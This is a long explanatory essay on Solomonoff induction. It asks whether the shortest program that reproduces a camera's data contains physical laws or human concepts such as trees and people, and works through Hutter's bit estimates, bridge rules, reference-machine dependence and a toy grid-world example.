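# Does the shortest program for sensory data describe physics or people?

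## The universal prior and the argument in four premises

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a mathematical theory of how to predict the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and discards each program once its output disagrees with the data. No computer can carry out the procedure in full, but researchers use it as an ideal against which to compare the methods that computers can run.

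Suppose a predictor receives only the sensor stream, a growing string of bits from a video camera. A person watching the footage would describe it with words like "tree" and "neighbour", but the shortest program that fully accounts for it may not use those words. It may consist of the laws of physics, the state in which the universe began, and a rule for finding the camera. Trees and neighbours would then occur in the program only as unlabelled patterns that it generates. Whether this is right depends on how one measures the length of a hypothesis.

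### Machines, programs and their lengths

Program length is measured on a Turing machine, a kind of machine Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other Turing machine when given a coded description of it. One universal machine is chosen in advance as the reference machine for the whole theory. A program is a finite string of bits given to that machine as input, and its length is the number of bits.

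With the machine fixed, simplicity becomes a number. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, define the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x as

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x },

the length of the shortest program p that makes the reference machine U output x. One thousand nines in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A random thousand-digit number almost always has high complexity, since the program has to contain the digits themselves. There is also a conditional version, K(x|y), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine receives y as extra input. Take a long, complicated string repeated over and over. Producing it from nothing takes many bits, but a program that already has one copy to hand only needs the instruction to repeat it.

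One worry is that K(x) depends on the choice of universal machine. But any universal machine can simulate any other with the right interpreter, so switching machines changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. This standard result appears in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*. If the constant is small, it hardly matters for long strings, though it can be large. For any string, however complicated, there is some universal machine on which its complexity is 1. Rathmanner and Hutter respond by assuming a "natural" machine, one for which a short interpreter exists on some agreed standard machine, and they admit that nobody has agreed on the standard.

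The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem here than in most uses of the theory. An engineer could design a reference machine with a built-in instruction that draws a tree, and the shortest program for a woodland video on that machine might well use it. So the question about physics and people only makes sense for machines without built-in instructions of that kind.

### How the prior predicts

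Write x for the sensor stream so far. Solomonoff's universal prior gives it the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with x (cutting each program off at the last bit it needs for the purpose, so that padding does not count twice). Each extra bit halves a program's weight. M(x) is also the probability that the reference machine would print x, and then perhaps more, if fair coin flips filled its input tape. To predict, one divides: the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the stream with a 1 added.

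Suppose, for example, that only two programs reproduce the stream so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter one prints a 1 next, and the longer one prints a 0. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, a ratio of four to one, so the predictor gives the 1 a probability of 80%. If a 0 arrives instead, the predictor discards the shorter program and gives the longer one all the weight.

The real sum has infinitely many terms and can't be computed, because some programs run forever without printing another bit and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Chedid (2026) explains in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* that one can only approach M(x) from below, by running programs and adding each one's weight when it succeeds.

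The universal prior averages over all the programs that fit the data, although people often speak of "the shortest program" as if the prior selected only one. This shorthand is mostly harmless, because the shortest program accounts for so much of the sum that M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)). But the computer scientist Marcus Hutter warns in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2010) that there are nearly as many programs that fit the past and then predict something completely different. These programs don't harm the averaged forecast, but in theory, although seldom in practice, they can spoil a forecast that relies on the shortest program alone.

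### What the prior guarantees

To compare forecasters one needs a score. Log loss is the usual one: when a bit arrives, the forecaster's loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to that bit. A forecaster that says 50% loses one bit, and one that was certain and correct loses nothing. The best-known fact about the universal prior is a bound on how far it can fall behind on this score. For any computable predictor μ there is a constant c, greater than zero, such that M(x) ≥ c·μ(x) for every string x. Chedid calls this property universal dominance. The constant is roughly 2^(−k), where k is the length of a program for μ, so taking logarithms gives

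−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + k + a constant for the machine.

A rival forecaster that can be written in k bits can therefore beat the universal prior by at most about k bits of total log loss, however long the stream. Against a 1,000-bit rival on a million-bit stream, the universal prior's extra loss averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

The proof takes any computable forecaster μ and uses it to compress the stream x, using few bits where the forecaster gave the actual data a high probability and many where it gave a low one. The compressed record is about −log₂ μ(x) bits long. Adding the forecaster and a decoder to the front of the record makes a program that prints x. This program is one of those in the sum, so M(x) is at least its weight. Hutter's *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives a matching bound for the shortest single program that prints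 x, whose length is at most −log μ(x) + K(μ), again up to a constant.

The proof does not depend on where x came from. The forecaster has to be computable, because it has to fit inside a program, but the universe does not have to be. Suppose a device emitted digits so irregular that no program could do better than guess them. The universal prior would fail on those digits, but so would every computable rival, and the gap would stay below k bits. If a rival used the device's past digits to predict something else in the stream, the prior would catch up there too. This guarantee is only relative, so it is of little help in a world where every computable forecaster does badly.

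Rathmanner and Hutter show a stronger result under a stronger assumption, that the source itself is computable. If a program generates the stream deterministically, then one minus the probability the prior assigns to the correct next bit, summed over all time, is at most K ln 2, where K is the complexity of the infinite stream. If K is 1,000 bits, the bound is about 693. Li and Teng (2026) prove in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a predictor that only approximates the ideal mixture can do far worse in some complex environments, although the average shortfall, weighted by the prior, stays small.

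These theorems constrain predictions but leave the inner structure of the programs open. For example, the program used in the proof of dominance need not contain a universe. It consists of a forecasting method and a record of where the data departed from the forecasts. The method could be quantum mechanics or a fisherman's rules of thumb about the weather, as long as somebody could write it down as a procedure. The theorems therefore don't determine whether the shortest program for a video describes quarks or neighbours.

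### World, sensor and noise

To find out, one has to count lengths, and Hutter provides the formula. He splits a probabilistic hypothesis into a world model Q, which gives a probability Q(u) to each possible history u of the universe, and an observation process S, which gives the probability S(o|u) that a particular observer in that universe records the data o. Together they give the data a probability P(o), the sum of S(o|u)·Q(u) over all histories. The total to minimise is

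Length(Q) + Length(S) + |log₂ P(data)|.

When Q contains laws and initial conditions, it is a physics program. S is the bridge rule, the procedure that turns states of the world into sensor bits. It includes an observer index, which gives the sensor's location in the world, and a rule for decoding physical states into readings. The last part of the total is the noise term, the number of bits needed to record whatever the hypothesis fails to predict. A deterministic hypothesis that predicts every bit correctly has a noise term of zero. A hypothesis that assigns 90% probability to each bit that arrives has a noise term of about 0.15 bits per bit of data, or about 152,000 bits for a stream of a million.

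The total must include S to rule out short programs that are useless for prediction. Hutter points to a tiny program that writes out the binary numbers in order, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, as one endless string. Its output contains every finite string, including a complete recording of our universe (assuming that a finite recording exists). But the program can't be used for prediction until somebody says where in the string to look, and that address is about as long as the recording itself. Including S adds the length of the address to the total, so the program no longer counts as a short description.

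The same sum decides between Sun-centred and Earth-centred models of the planets. Putting the Sun at the centre simplifies Q but lengthens S, because astronomers record what they see from the Earth and the hypothesis needs a change of coordinates. If both models fitted the old astronomical tables perfectly, the Sun-centred one would win only if it saved more bits in Q than it added to S.

Hutter illustrates the trade-off between program length and noise with the binary digits of π, which begin 11001001. He lets the observer see the string directly, so S plays no role. One hypothesis treats the digits as fair coin flips. Its program is very short, but it gives a string of t digits the probability 2^(−t), so its noise term is t bits. The other hypothesis computes π, which takes a longer program but leaves a noise term of zero. The longer, deterministic program therefore has the smaller total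 of length plus noise as soon as t exceeds the difference between the two program lengths.

Hutter gives no figure for the difference, so suppose it is 400 bits. Coin flipping is then ahead by 372 bits after the 28 digits he prints, the two hypotheses are level after 400 digits, and the π program is ahead by 9,600 bits after 10,000. If these are the only two hypotheses, the switch is abrupt. The odds are 1,024 to 1 for coin flips after 390 digits and 1,024 to 1 for π after 410, so the probability assigned to the correct next digit rises from barely above 50% to about 99.95% over those 20 digits.

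Two points from this example also apply to cameras and universes. First, a hypothesis's program length is counted only once, whereas noise accumulates for as long as the data keep coming, so a long program can shorten the total description of a long stream if it removes enough noise. Second, data that look patternless may come from a short program. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whom Hutter cites, has suggested that even the apparent randomness of quantum physics comes from a small program. If he is right, and if anyone could find that program, the noise terms of all current physical theories would shrink greatly.

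### The argument

Hutter was looking for a way to judge theories of everything, and he did not set out an argument about people and trees. Most of the material for one is in his paper all the same. In numbered form it runs:

1. The universal prior favours the shortest total description of the sensor stream.
2. In a rich stream, one set of physical laws replaces many special rules.
3. Locating the sensor in the world and decoding its readings costs little by comparison.
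4. Human-level concepts add no predictive information to the laws plus the state of the world, so the shortest program need not contain them as parts.

The conclusion is that people appear in the shortest program only implicitly, meaning that one could compute them from its states but no separate part of it corresponds to them.

Premise 1 nearly restates the definitions, with two qualifications mentioned earlier. The prior averages over programs, and program lengths are measured on a reference machine that is assumed to be natural. It would be hard to reject the premise and keep the theory.

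Hutter argues for premise 2 by imagining two theories, each with its own domain. If they agree wherever the domains overlap, one can join them, and the joint program will nearly always be shorter than the two separate ones, because the numbers and mathematics they share need writing down only once. If they disagree in the overlap, as particle and wave theories did about atoms, the conflict has to be resolved. One could invent a third theory just for the overlap, but a single theory that covers both domains, as quantum theory did, is simpler.

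The same reasoning applies to a camera that runs for years and records falling cups, rainbows, rust and tides. A rulebook with a separate entry for each phenomenon grows as new phenomena turn up, while the laws of physics stay the same length. Simulating a tide atom by atom would take an extremely long time, but this doesn't count against physics because the total doesn't include running time.

Hutter's reasoning establishes that a unified theory beats a collection of separate theories that are equally accurate, but not that it beats a rough theory. His formula allows for rough theories, because a hypothesis can leave data unpredicted, but this makes its noise term larger. Physics also has a huge noise term if quantum events are random, but bits that no candidate can predict add the same amount to every total, so they don't affect the comparison. The result depends on whether physics predicts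 enough bits that a rougher model misses to make up for its extra length. This varies with the stream, which is why the premise includes the word "rich".

Hutter's rough estimates support premise 3: picking out one human observer takes about a hundred bits, while the laws take many thousands. But his S must specify the observer's orientation and powers of perception as well as a location, and he doesn't estimate how many bits the first two need. The premise is therefore well supported for the observer index but more or less a guess for the decoding.

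The fourth premise is the one that excludes people, and it has the least support in print. Hutter only remarks in passing that everything beyond the fundamental theory, chemistry included, is "emergent". The missing steps are not difficult to supply, however. Let s be the complete state of the world at some moment and let c be a fact that one can compute from s, for instance that a tree stands in front of the camera. Then

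P(next reading | laws, s, c) = P(next reading | laws, s).

Anyone who has s already has c, so mentioning c changes no probabilities and removes no noise. A program that included c without using it would not be the shortest, because deleting c would save bits without changing the output.

This argument is sound as a claim about information, but it doesn't establish which program is shortest. A concept that adds no information to the full state might still shorten the code that specifies the state or the code that finds the sensor within it, and then the shortest program would contain the concept. On the first possibility, a defender of the argument can reply that the program specifies only the beginning of the universe, long before there were trees, and the laws produce the rest (with the noise term recording how any random events turned out). The second possibility is harder to dismiss because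 a camera is itself a human-level object.

The two main replies to the argument dispute premises 2 and 3. The first is that a coarse-grained model, whose variables (such as temperature or "tree") each summarise many microscopic states, may have the shorter total length. The second is that the bridge rule may take many bits to specify.

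## A camera that films the universe

Premises 2 and 3 are claims about numbers of bits, and Hutter is one of the few people who have tried to estimate them. To avoid disputes about what a human observer is, he replaces the observer with an ordinary video camera, which is an object in the universe it films. The camera may be fixed in place on Earth or mounted on a robot. The sensor stream is the file that stores its signal, which grows over time.

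In the simplest case nothing is random. The physics program q then runs on the reference machine U and prints a string u that encodes the whole history of the universe, something like a high-resolution three-dimensional film from the big bang to the end. The bridge rule s takes u as input and prints the camera's record o:

U(q) = u and U(s, u) = o.

There is no noise term, so Hutter selects the pair (q, s) with the smallest Length(q) + Length(s) among those that reproduce every bit recorded so far. He then keeps running that pair to predict later bits.

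The camera records electrons and quasars only indirectly, by filming the dial or screen of an instrument, and physicists interpret the reading. Hutter concludes that the bit string is the only observation and that people construct everything else from it, as "pure 'imagination'". An electron, like a human neighbour, therefore belongs in the selected pair only if including it makes the total shorter.

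A complete theory, on his account, has to specify five things. He puts numbers on only two of them.

| Ingredient | Where it enters the total | Hutter's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | Physics program | No separate figure |
| Evolution (the laws) | Physics program | About 160,000 bits, perhaps 16,000 when compressed |
| Localization of the observer | Bridge rule | 111 bits |
| Perception ability of the observer | Bridge rule | No figure |
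| Random noise | Noise term | No figure; it grows with the stream |

### How long are the laws?

For the laws, Hutter takes the standard model of particle physics, which covers all known phenomena except gravity, and adds a theory of gravity. He pretends that the two together are a theory of everything, although physicists have not managed to unify them. The equations fit on one line, and the twenty or so measured constants fill the rest of a page. A second page defines the symbols, and a third builds up numbers and sets from nothing. He guesses that a working C program for all this would take about ten pages, or 20,000 characters of eight bits each, for a total of 160,000 bits. He conjectures that the shortest equivalent program for a universal Turing machine is much shorter, maybe a tenth of that.

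He calls these numbers a rule of thumb, and he admits that the axioms are probably inconsistent and that nobody knows exactly how to get from them to a simulation. But even the larger figure is small next to the data, since a camera that records a million bits a second produces 160,000 bits in about a sixth of a second.

Much lower figures circulate in online discussions. One is tens or hundreds of bits for the laws. Another is at most 500 bits for picking out our universe within string theory, plus a few hundred for the core of string theory itself. These are about twenty to several thousand times smaller than Hutter's range, but his range is for a program that runs, with arithmetic defined from scratch. The string-theory figure leaves out the mathematics needed for calculations, and the person who wrote "tens" meant it as a cautious minimum.

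The measured constants alone take more than tens of bits. Hutter cites a general result that a constant fitted to n observations needs about ½ log₂ n bits, because further digits would make no detectable difference. With a trillion observations, that is about 20 bits per constant, or about 400 bits for twenty constants, unless someone discovers a formula that connects them.

*Seeking Inspiration from the Standard Model in Order to Go Beyond it* uses a third way of counting, which measures the information in the Standard Model's structure and parameters that physicists have yet to explain. It leaves out the bits needed to define the model's concepts in everyday language, on the ground that this number would be huge and of no scientific interest. That makes sense for comparing one physical theory with another, but the universal prior also requires definitions, in the reference machine's instructions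 rather than in everyday language. Hutter's count, though rough, is therefore the relevant one here.

### Why the program starts at the beginning

Hutter's ten pages include no separate entry for the initial conditions, which could take far more bits than the laws. One cubic centimetre of air holds about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules, each with three coordinates of position and three of velocity. Even at ten bits per coordinate, describing the air takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ bits, roughly 10¹⁶ times the length of the laws. A program that started from the exact state of the world this morning would be much longer still.

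The early universe was much simpler, a hot and almost uniform gas that one can describe in a few lines. If the laws are deterministic, everything later comes from running them:

K(state at time t) ≤ K(laws) + K(initial state) + K(t) + a constant.

The age of the universe, counted in the shortest units of time that physicists consider meaningful, is a number about 200 bits long. So the exact state of the air this morning also has a short description, although working out the state from that description would take an immense amount of computation. The cosmologist Max Tegmark made this argument about the quantum state of the universe in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (1996).

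Randomness is the obvious difficulty. A billion tosses of a fair coin come from a very simple process, but writing down the exact sequence takes about a billion bits. Tegmark's argument relies on Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome occurs in some branch of the universe. The collection of all branches can be simple while the contents of one branch are complicated, as the physicist Markus Müller explains in *Law without law* (2019). *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* presents this as an objection to Tegmark. It distinguishes the algorithmic information in the whole from the "apparent information" in a single branch and raises the question of which one science deals with.

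A camera sits in one branch, so its record contains apparent information. The total length is nearly the same whether quantum mechanics involves branching or chance. If the branches that match the record have a combined probability p, singling them out takes −log₂ p bits, and treating the same events as chance adds −log₂ p bits to the noise term. Only events that leave a trace in the record count, because P(o) sums the probabilities of all histories that would produce the same record. An atom that decays unseen in another galaxy adds nothing, and neither does the exact arrangement of the molecules in the cubic centimetre of air, unless the camera somehow picks it up.

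Because the program starts with the early universe, its initial conditions don't have to include people. If it started on the day somebody switched the camera on, it would need a description of the woods and the neighbours, or at least a probability distribution that made them likely.

### Finding the camera

Hutter locates an observer in three steps. About 10²² stars exist now, in 10¹¹ galaxies of 10¹¹ stars each, and he estimates that 3 × 10²² have ever existed, including earlier generations. If these are sorted by date of creation, the Sun's place in the list takes about 75 bits to specify. Picking Earth out of eight planets takes 3 more bits, and picking one person out of 7 billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, less than 1% of even his lower figure for the laws. Doubling the number of stars adds only one bit, so a vast universe is no great disadvantage to a theory.

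Hutter's count of 111 bits omits the locators that the program s needs. A locator is a procedure that finds the instances of a concept in the states of the physics program. The program s receives u, a gigantic string in which nothing is labeled "star", so it needs a locator for stars before it can sort them by age. It needs another for planets and a third for people. The locator for people would put a human concept into the shortest program and so contradict the argument's conclusion.

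Hutter mentions an alternative that avoids the difficulty, which is to give the observer's coordinates in space and time. He says this takes "more but still only very few bits", but doesn't calculate how many. The observable universe is about 9 × 10²⁶ metres across, so fixing a position to the nearest centimetre takes about 96 bits in each of three directions. Fixing the time to a hundredth of a second takes another 65. The total is about 350 bits, or a little over 800 at the finest scale that physicists consider meaningful. If the universe is larger than the part we can see, each doubling of its width adds three bits.

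A program that recognises people in raw data about particles would almost certainly be longer than the few hundred extra bits that coordinates require. So if the choice is between coordinates and a list of human beings, the shortest program uses coordinates.

Coordinates have their own weakness if the laws are random, because in almost every rerun of the same laws from the same beginning, the spot they specify will be empty space. Since the early universe was nearly uniform, no point is special in advance, and s can use whichever point is simplest to name. The noise term then has to include the improbability of a camera appearing there. If a typical history contains at least one suitable camera in a region the size of the observable universe, this adds at most about 350 bits, roughly what the coordinates would have taken. If only one history in a million contains such a camera, it adds another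 20 bits.

The camera's location alone does not determine its pixels. Specifying its orientation might take tens of bits, and decoding the matter there into readings could take many more.

Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, argues that physics keeps its advantage even when the data are about a person. He adapts Hutter's scheme by replacing the camera's record with the states of a whole brain. He notes that the brain's memory capacity is at least in the petabyte range, or about 10¹⁶ bits, and that a mind assembled at random would need a description of similar length. He expects the shortest description of a person who really lived to be orders of magnitude shorter. It would generate the history of the universe from the laws of physics and then extract that person's brain states.

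Leuenberger stresses that extraction can involve any amount of computation, not just copying out a stretch of u. He also assumes deterministic physics for simplicity. With random laws, the accidents that shaped a particular life would enter the noise term, and the saving would shrink by the number of bits needed to specify them. His argument implies that a program can produce a record full of human detail without having any parts that describe people.

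### The string that contains every universe

A program's length has to include the bits that specify the location, even though 111 or 350 bits make so little difference. Otherwise, the tiny program that prints all the binary numbers in order would beat every physical theory.

The address of a recording is rarely much shorter than the recording itself. When the binary numbers are written in a row, 11011100101110111…, the pattern 1010 first occurs at position 26. In binary, 26 is 11010, so the address takes five bits, one more than the pattern. Some patterns happen to turn up sooner (1011 starts at position 2), but most can't. There are 2ⁿ recordings of n bits and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ addresses of n − 10 bits or fewer, so fewer than one recording in a thousand has an address ten or more bits shorter than itself.

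Tegmark uses the same fact about numbers to defend multiverse theories, which hold that many universes exist. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports his reasoning and criticises it. An arbitrary integer n takes about log₂ n bits to specify, while a very short program generates all the integers. Tegmark infers that an ensemble can be simpler than one of its members, so a multiverse can be simpler than a single universe. This is right about program lengths, but a predictor receives one stream from one place in one universe, and by Hutter's rule the bits that the ensemble saves are needed again to specify that place.

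A cleverer way to use the all-numbers string is to compute the address from our universe's laws, which are presumably short, instead of writing it out. The total would then be moderate, but s would contain all of physics and the string would be unnecessary.

Hutter makes this point about a different catalogue, a program that runs all possible programs side by side, generating every computable universe. Finding our universe in its output requires specifying the program q that generates it. The total length is Length(q) + Length(s) plus a constant, slightly longer than using q directly. Moving bits between the world q and the bridge rule s has little effect on the sum, so a hypothesis can't get rid of its human concepts by moving them from q to s. If the shortest way to find the camera used the concept of a person, that concept would be in the shortest program.

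### Sun-centred and Earth-centred models

Hutter puts the choice between the two classical models of the planets into an inequality. Let q_G and s_G be the world and observation programs of the Earth-centred (geocentric) model, and q_H and s_H those of the Sun-centred (heliocentric) one, with the change of coordinates included in s_H. If both models fit the data perfectly, the Sun-centred model wins if and only if

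Length(q_G) − Length(q_H) > Length(s_H) − Length(s_G).

Suppose removing the ancient model's many adjustable circles saves 2,000 bits, and the change of coordinates adds 500 bits to the observation program (invented figures, as Hutter gives none). The total program is then 1,500 bits shorter with the Sun-centred model.

This was roughly the situation after Copernicus, whose model was simpler but at first predicted no better. Kepler's later refinements did predict better, so the noise term matters too. For a deterministic model, this term amounts to a table of the bits it gets wrong. Hutter uses the astronomical tables available in 1600 as the data. If Kepler's ellipses get two more binary digits right in each of 10,000 entries, the Earth-centred model needs 20,000 extra bits of corrections, and the bits needed to change coordinates hardly matter.

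Like the Earth-centred model, a model of a woodland video in terms of trees and neighbours stays close to what the camera records, so the translation from model to recording can be short. A physical model starts further from the recording and needs a longer translation. By Hutter's inequality, this gives the human-level model an advantage, but only of as many bits as the translation takes.

### Starting from the observer instead

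Hutter partly assumes the physical world he arrives at. He explicitly assumes that the observer's experience is a single binary sequence, that an objective world exists independently of any observer, that this world is computable, that the observer is a computable process within it, and that the programs for both world and observer are chosen at random. Müller keeps the assumption about experience and tries to derive something like the objective world.

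The basic objects in Müller's theory are observer states, which he encodes as finite strings of bits, and he does not assume space, matter or laws. A state contains everything an observer remembers and currently perceives, consciously or not. If the current state is x, the next bit is a with probability P(a|x), where P is the universal prior, rescaled so that the probabilities of the two possible next bits add to one. He treats these probabilities as real chances, not as anyone's degrees of belief.

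Müller's central theorem is that, for any computable probability law μ, the chances P(a|x) converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)) as the string x grows. This bound is minuscule for a law of 16,000 bits, but making a law ten bits shorter raises its bound by a factor of 1,024, so the theorem favours simple laws. A simple law can still produce complicated observations. In Müller's example, a physicist measures a particle's spin in two directions alternately, and the results follow an elementary rule but are as irregular as coin tosses.

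If μ is simple, a short program makes the reference machine turn random input bits into outputs with the probabilities of μ. The machine also has a working memory while it runs, and the observer's bits are only the part that reaches the output. Modeling the hidden memory would help the observer predict the next bit. Müller identifies the whole computation, including the memory, with what observers call the external world. A computation with a short program also starts in a simple state and tends to grow more complicated, so an observer who extrapolates backwards will find simpler and simpler states, back to a first one. Müller compares this with the big bang.

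The theory depends on several assumptions. Its observers never forget anything, and Müller calls his postulates "deficient" for that reason. He has not proved that convergence to some computable law happens with total probability one, so he assumes that it happens. A prior that favours short programs will also favour simple laws, so the derivation isn't independent evidence that the world is simple. The more surprising result is that a small record would appear to come from a larger process.

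The theorem supports physics over people less than it first seems to, because it doesn't require the larger process to consist of particles in space. Müller warns against expecting the parts of the computation to closely match the parts of the world, and he allows that several equally short programs may produce the same chances by different computations. If the shortest program for μ tracked temperatures or trees, that would be the external world in his sense.

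Müller's treatment of other observers is more useful to the argument. Suppose Alice, a guinea pig, meets another guinea pig called Bob. Alice's state is a function f_A of the state of the world process, and Bob's state is another function, f_B, of the same process. Müller calls f_A and f_B locator functions. He proves that if Bob's record keeps growing and Bob forgets nothing, the probabilities of Bob's next bit in Alice's world converge to the chances Bob himself faces. If Bob's record is short, the two can differ, a possibility Müller calls a "probabilistic zombie". In both cases, the process needs no component that corresponds to Bob, because a computable function gives his state from the state of the process.

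### A machine that already knows about people

All the lengths so far assume a natural reference machine. Suppose we add a library of human concepts to such a machine, with ready-made routines for trees, faces and conversations. A model that uses the library becomes shorter, but by at most about the length of the library, because a program for the original machine could always include the library itself. Call this maximum saving c. If the physics model was shorter by G bits on the original machine, the new machine can reverse the ranking only if c is greater than G.

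The size of G depends on how well the two models predict. Suppose the physics program is 160,000 bits longer than the human-level model (with the bridge rules included), but its better predictions save one bit in every thousand. On a stream of a million bits a second, it saves 1,000 bits a second, so it makes up for its extra length in under three minutes and is ahead by about 86 million bits after a day. To reverse that lead, the machine would need nearly 11 megabytes of built-in human concepts. After a year it would need nearly 4 gigabytes, and the lead would eventually outgrow any fixed library of concepts.

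All of this assumes that physics predicts better. If the two models predict equally well, G is the difference between their program lengths and stays the same however long the stream becomes. That difference may be only a few thousand bits in either direction, so a library of a few kilobytes could determine which program is shorter. A longer stream wouldn't change this, because the ranking depends on the difference between the two totals. The usual claim that the choice of machine hardly matters for long strings, found for instance in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011), concerns the constant's share of the total.

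According to Müller, earlier results show that averaging over all machines cannot, even in principle, remove the choice of machine. He therefore counts as predictions of his theory only those that are the same for every universal machine. There are many of these in the long run, because the forecasts of any two universal priors converge with probability one as the data accumulate.

This defence conflicts with another one. Nobody can compute a universal prior, but its supporters usually answer that people can approximate it. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that every computable predictor fails to predict some computable sequence. We can construct that sequence by always choosing the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor never gives the correct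 next bit a probability above one half, so the probability it assigns to the whole sequence shrinks to zero as the sequence grows. Another computable predictor may forecast this sequence perfectly and fail on a different one.

Convergence theorems require that the two predictors agree about which events have probability zero, and two approximations of the universal prior may not. They can then disagree forever, and may even move towards complete disagreement while they receive the same data. A supporter of Solomonoff's theory must therefore either keep the convergence and accept a prior that no person or machine can use, or use an approximation and accept that the influence of the reference machine may never wear off. One could admit only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero, but this would exclude some computable patterns in advance, and the universal prior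 was supposed to exclude none.

Even with the ideal prior, a machine with the library of human concepts and a machine without it may come to give almost identical probabilities for the next frame of the video. Their shortest programs may still differ, with only one containing a routine for trees.

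## An agent in a coloured grid and the price of the bridge rule

Premise 3 is that the bridge rule adds little to the program's length, but Hutter's figures support this only for the observer index. What the rest of the rule does is easier to see in a world small enough to write out in full, such as this one from online discussions of induction. An imaginary agent called Cai sees only patches of cyan (C), yellow (Y) and magenta (M). Cai has seen sixteen patches in groups of four, CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, and has to predict the next group.

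Cai supposes that the world is a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles that all change together at each step, following fixed rules about neighbouring tiles. The grid is three tiles by three, and each tile is white, black or grey. Tiles that touch only at a corner don't affect each other. Cai takes itself to be the black tile in the middle, so it can sense only the four tiles next to it. It assumes that the patches in a group report the tiles to the south, west, north and east, in that order.

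### Two explanations of sixteen patches

Hypothesis A has a simple bridge rule, under which black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. Its physics is more complicated. A grey tile swaps shades with the white tiles next to it, except that a white tile between a white tile and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it also touches a third white tile.

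Hypothesis B keeps only the exchange of grey and white. Its bridge rule is the same as A's, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black. Both hypotheses can start from the same grid, with the bottom row and the centre black, the eastern tile grey and the rest white. They first differ at the third group, where the northern patch is cyan. The northern tile has turned black under A, but under B it has turned grey and Cai misperceives it.

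Suppose, as a simplification, that a choice among n options takes log₂ n bits. There are six ways to match three colours to three shades, so the match takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Cai's position among nine tiles takes 3.2 bits, and the order of the four directions takes 4.6. A's bridge rule consists of these three choices, so it takes 10.3 bits. B's exception specifies one of four directions, one of three shades and one of two wrong colours, which is 24 options, or 4.6 bits.

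On the physics side, both hypotheses need the starting shades of the eight tiles around Cai (12.7 bits) and the choice of which two shades exchange (1.6 bits). Each of A's two extra laws specifies the shade of the tile that changes, the pair of shades on either side of it and the new shade. That is 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 options, or 5.2 bits per law, and the proviso about a third white tile takes 1.6 more. The totals are 36.5 bits for A and 29.2 for B, so the universal prior would favour B by about 160 to 1. (The count leaves out the code that defines terms such as "exchange", and another reference machine would give other figures.)

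Neither hypothesis is yet shorter than a plain list of the sixteen patches, which takes only 25.4 bits. Each would become shorter if its predictions held, B with the fifth group and A with the sixth.

A and B can't both hold, because their laws predict different observations at the next step, CYCM under A and CMCM under B. If CYCM arrives, a supporter of B can add a second exception to the bridge rule, that a grey tile to the west looks yellow, which adds another 4.6 bits. The repaired hypothesis fits all the data and agrees with A at every later step, because both alternate between CYYY and CYCM.

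| Hypothesis | Physics (bits) | Bridge rule (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.2 | 10.3 | 36.5 |
| B | 14.3 | 14.9 | 29.2 |
| B with a second exception | 14.3 | 19.5 | 33.8 |

A and the repaired B describe different worlds. In A, the northern tile keeps turning black and white. In the repaired B, grey moves back and forth around the top of the grid, and Cai misperceives it in two directions. The repaired B has simpler physics than A but a more complex bridge rule. No future patch can distinguish them, and the prior depends only on the combined length of the physics and the bridge rule, so the repaired B is favoured by 2.8 bits, or about 7 to 1. On a reference machine where each exception took two more bits, A would be favoured instead.

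If the complexity of the bridge rule didn't count, the whole universe could be a single apricot, with a separate rule to connect each of its atoms to some complicated experience. Scoring the combined complexity of the physics and the bridge rule excludes this hypothesis, as it excludes the string of all binary numbers. If only the bridge rule counted, the best hypothesis would fill the world with objects shaped exactly like the agent's experiences, because they would need hardly any translation. A model in terms of trees and neighbours is a step towards that extreme, so a complex bridge rule might seem to favour it.

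### Reading a real camera

Cai's bridge rule is short because the observer is one tile and every tile has a shade. A camera contains roughly 10²⁵ atoms, and nothing in the state of the quantum fields marks any of them as part of a pixel. The index that locates the camera takes a few hundred bits. The large uncertainty is the length of the decoder, which turns the fields at that location into pixel values.

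In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a proposal for how an agent should reason about a universe that contains it, Kosoy and Appel think the whole bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics and far fewer than the state of the universe. They don't calculate either comparison, and the range is very wide, since Hutter's laws take at most 160,000 bits and a single cubic centimetre of air takes about 10²¹. Kosoy explained the lower limit in an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Physicists state their theories in terms of fields or particles, and she called the translation from those to what an eye will see when the head turns two degrees "monstrous".

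The decoder's complexity depends on where it reads the data. If it started from the light that reaches the lens, it would need rules for focusing, colour filters, exposure, image processing and the file format. But the physics program already simulates the lens, the chip and the chip's software, so the decoder can read the finished bits from the cable that leads to the storage device. For that it needs a field quantity to measure, a small region to average over and a threshold above which the reading counts as a 1.

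The decoder also has to follow a moving piece of matter, because the Earth travels around the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second and a region fixed in space would leave the cable almost at once. It also has to recover the timing of the bits from the signal, as the receiving end of any data cable does. An ordinary quartz clock is off by a few parts in a million, so on a stream of a million bits a second, a decoder that sampled at fixed intervals would slip by a few bits every second and soon read the wrong ones.

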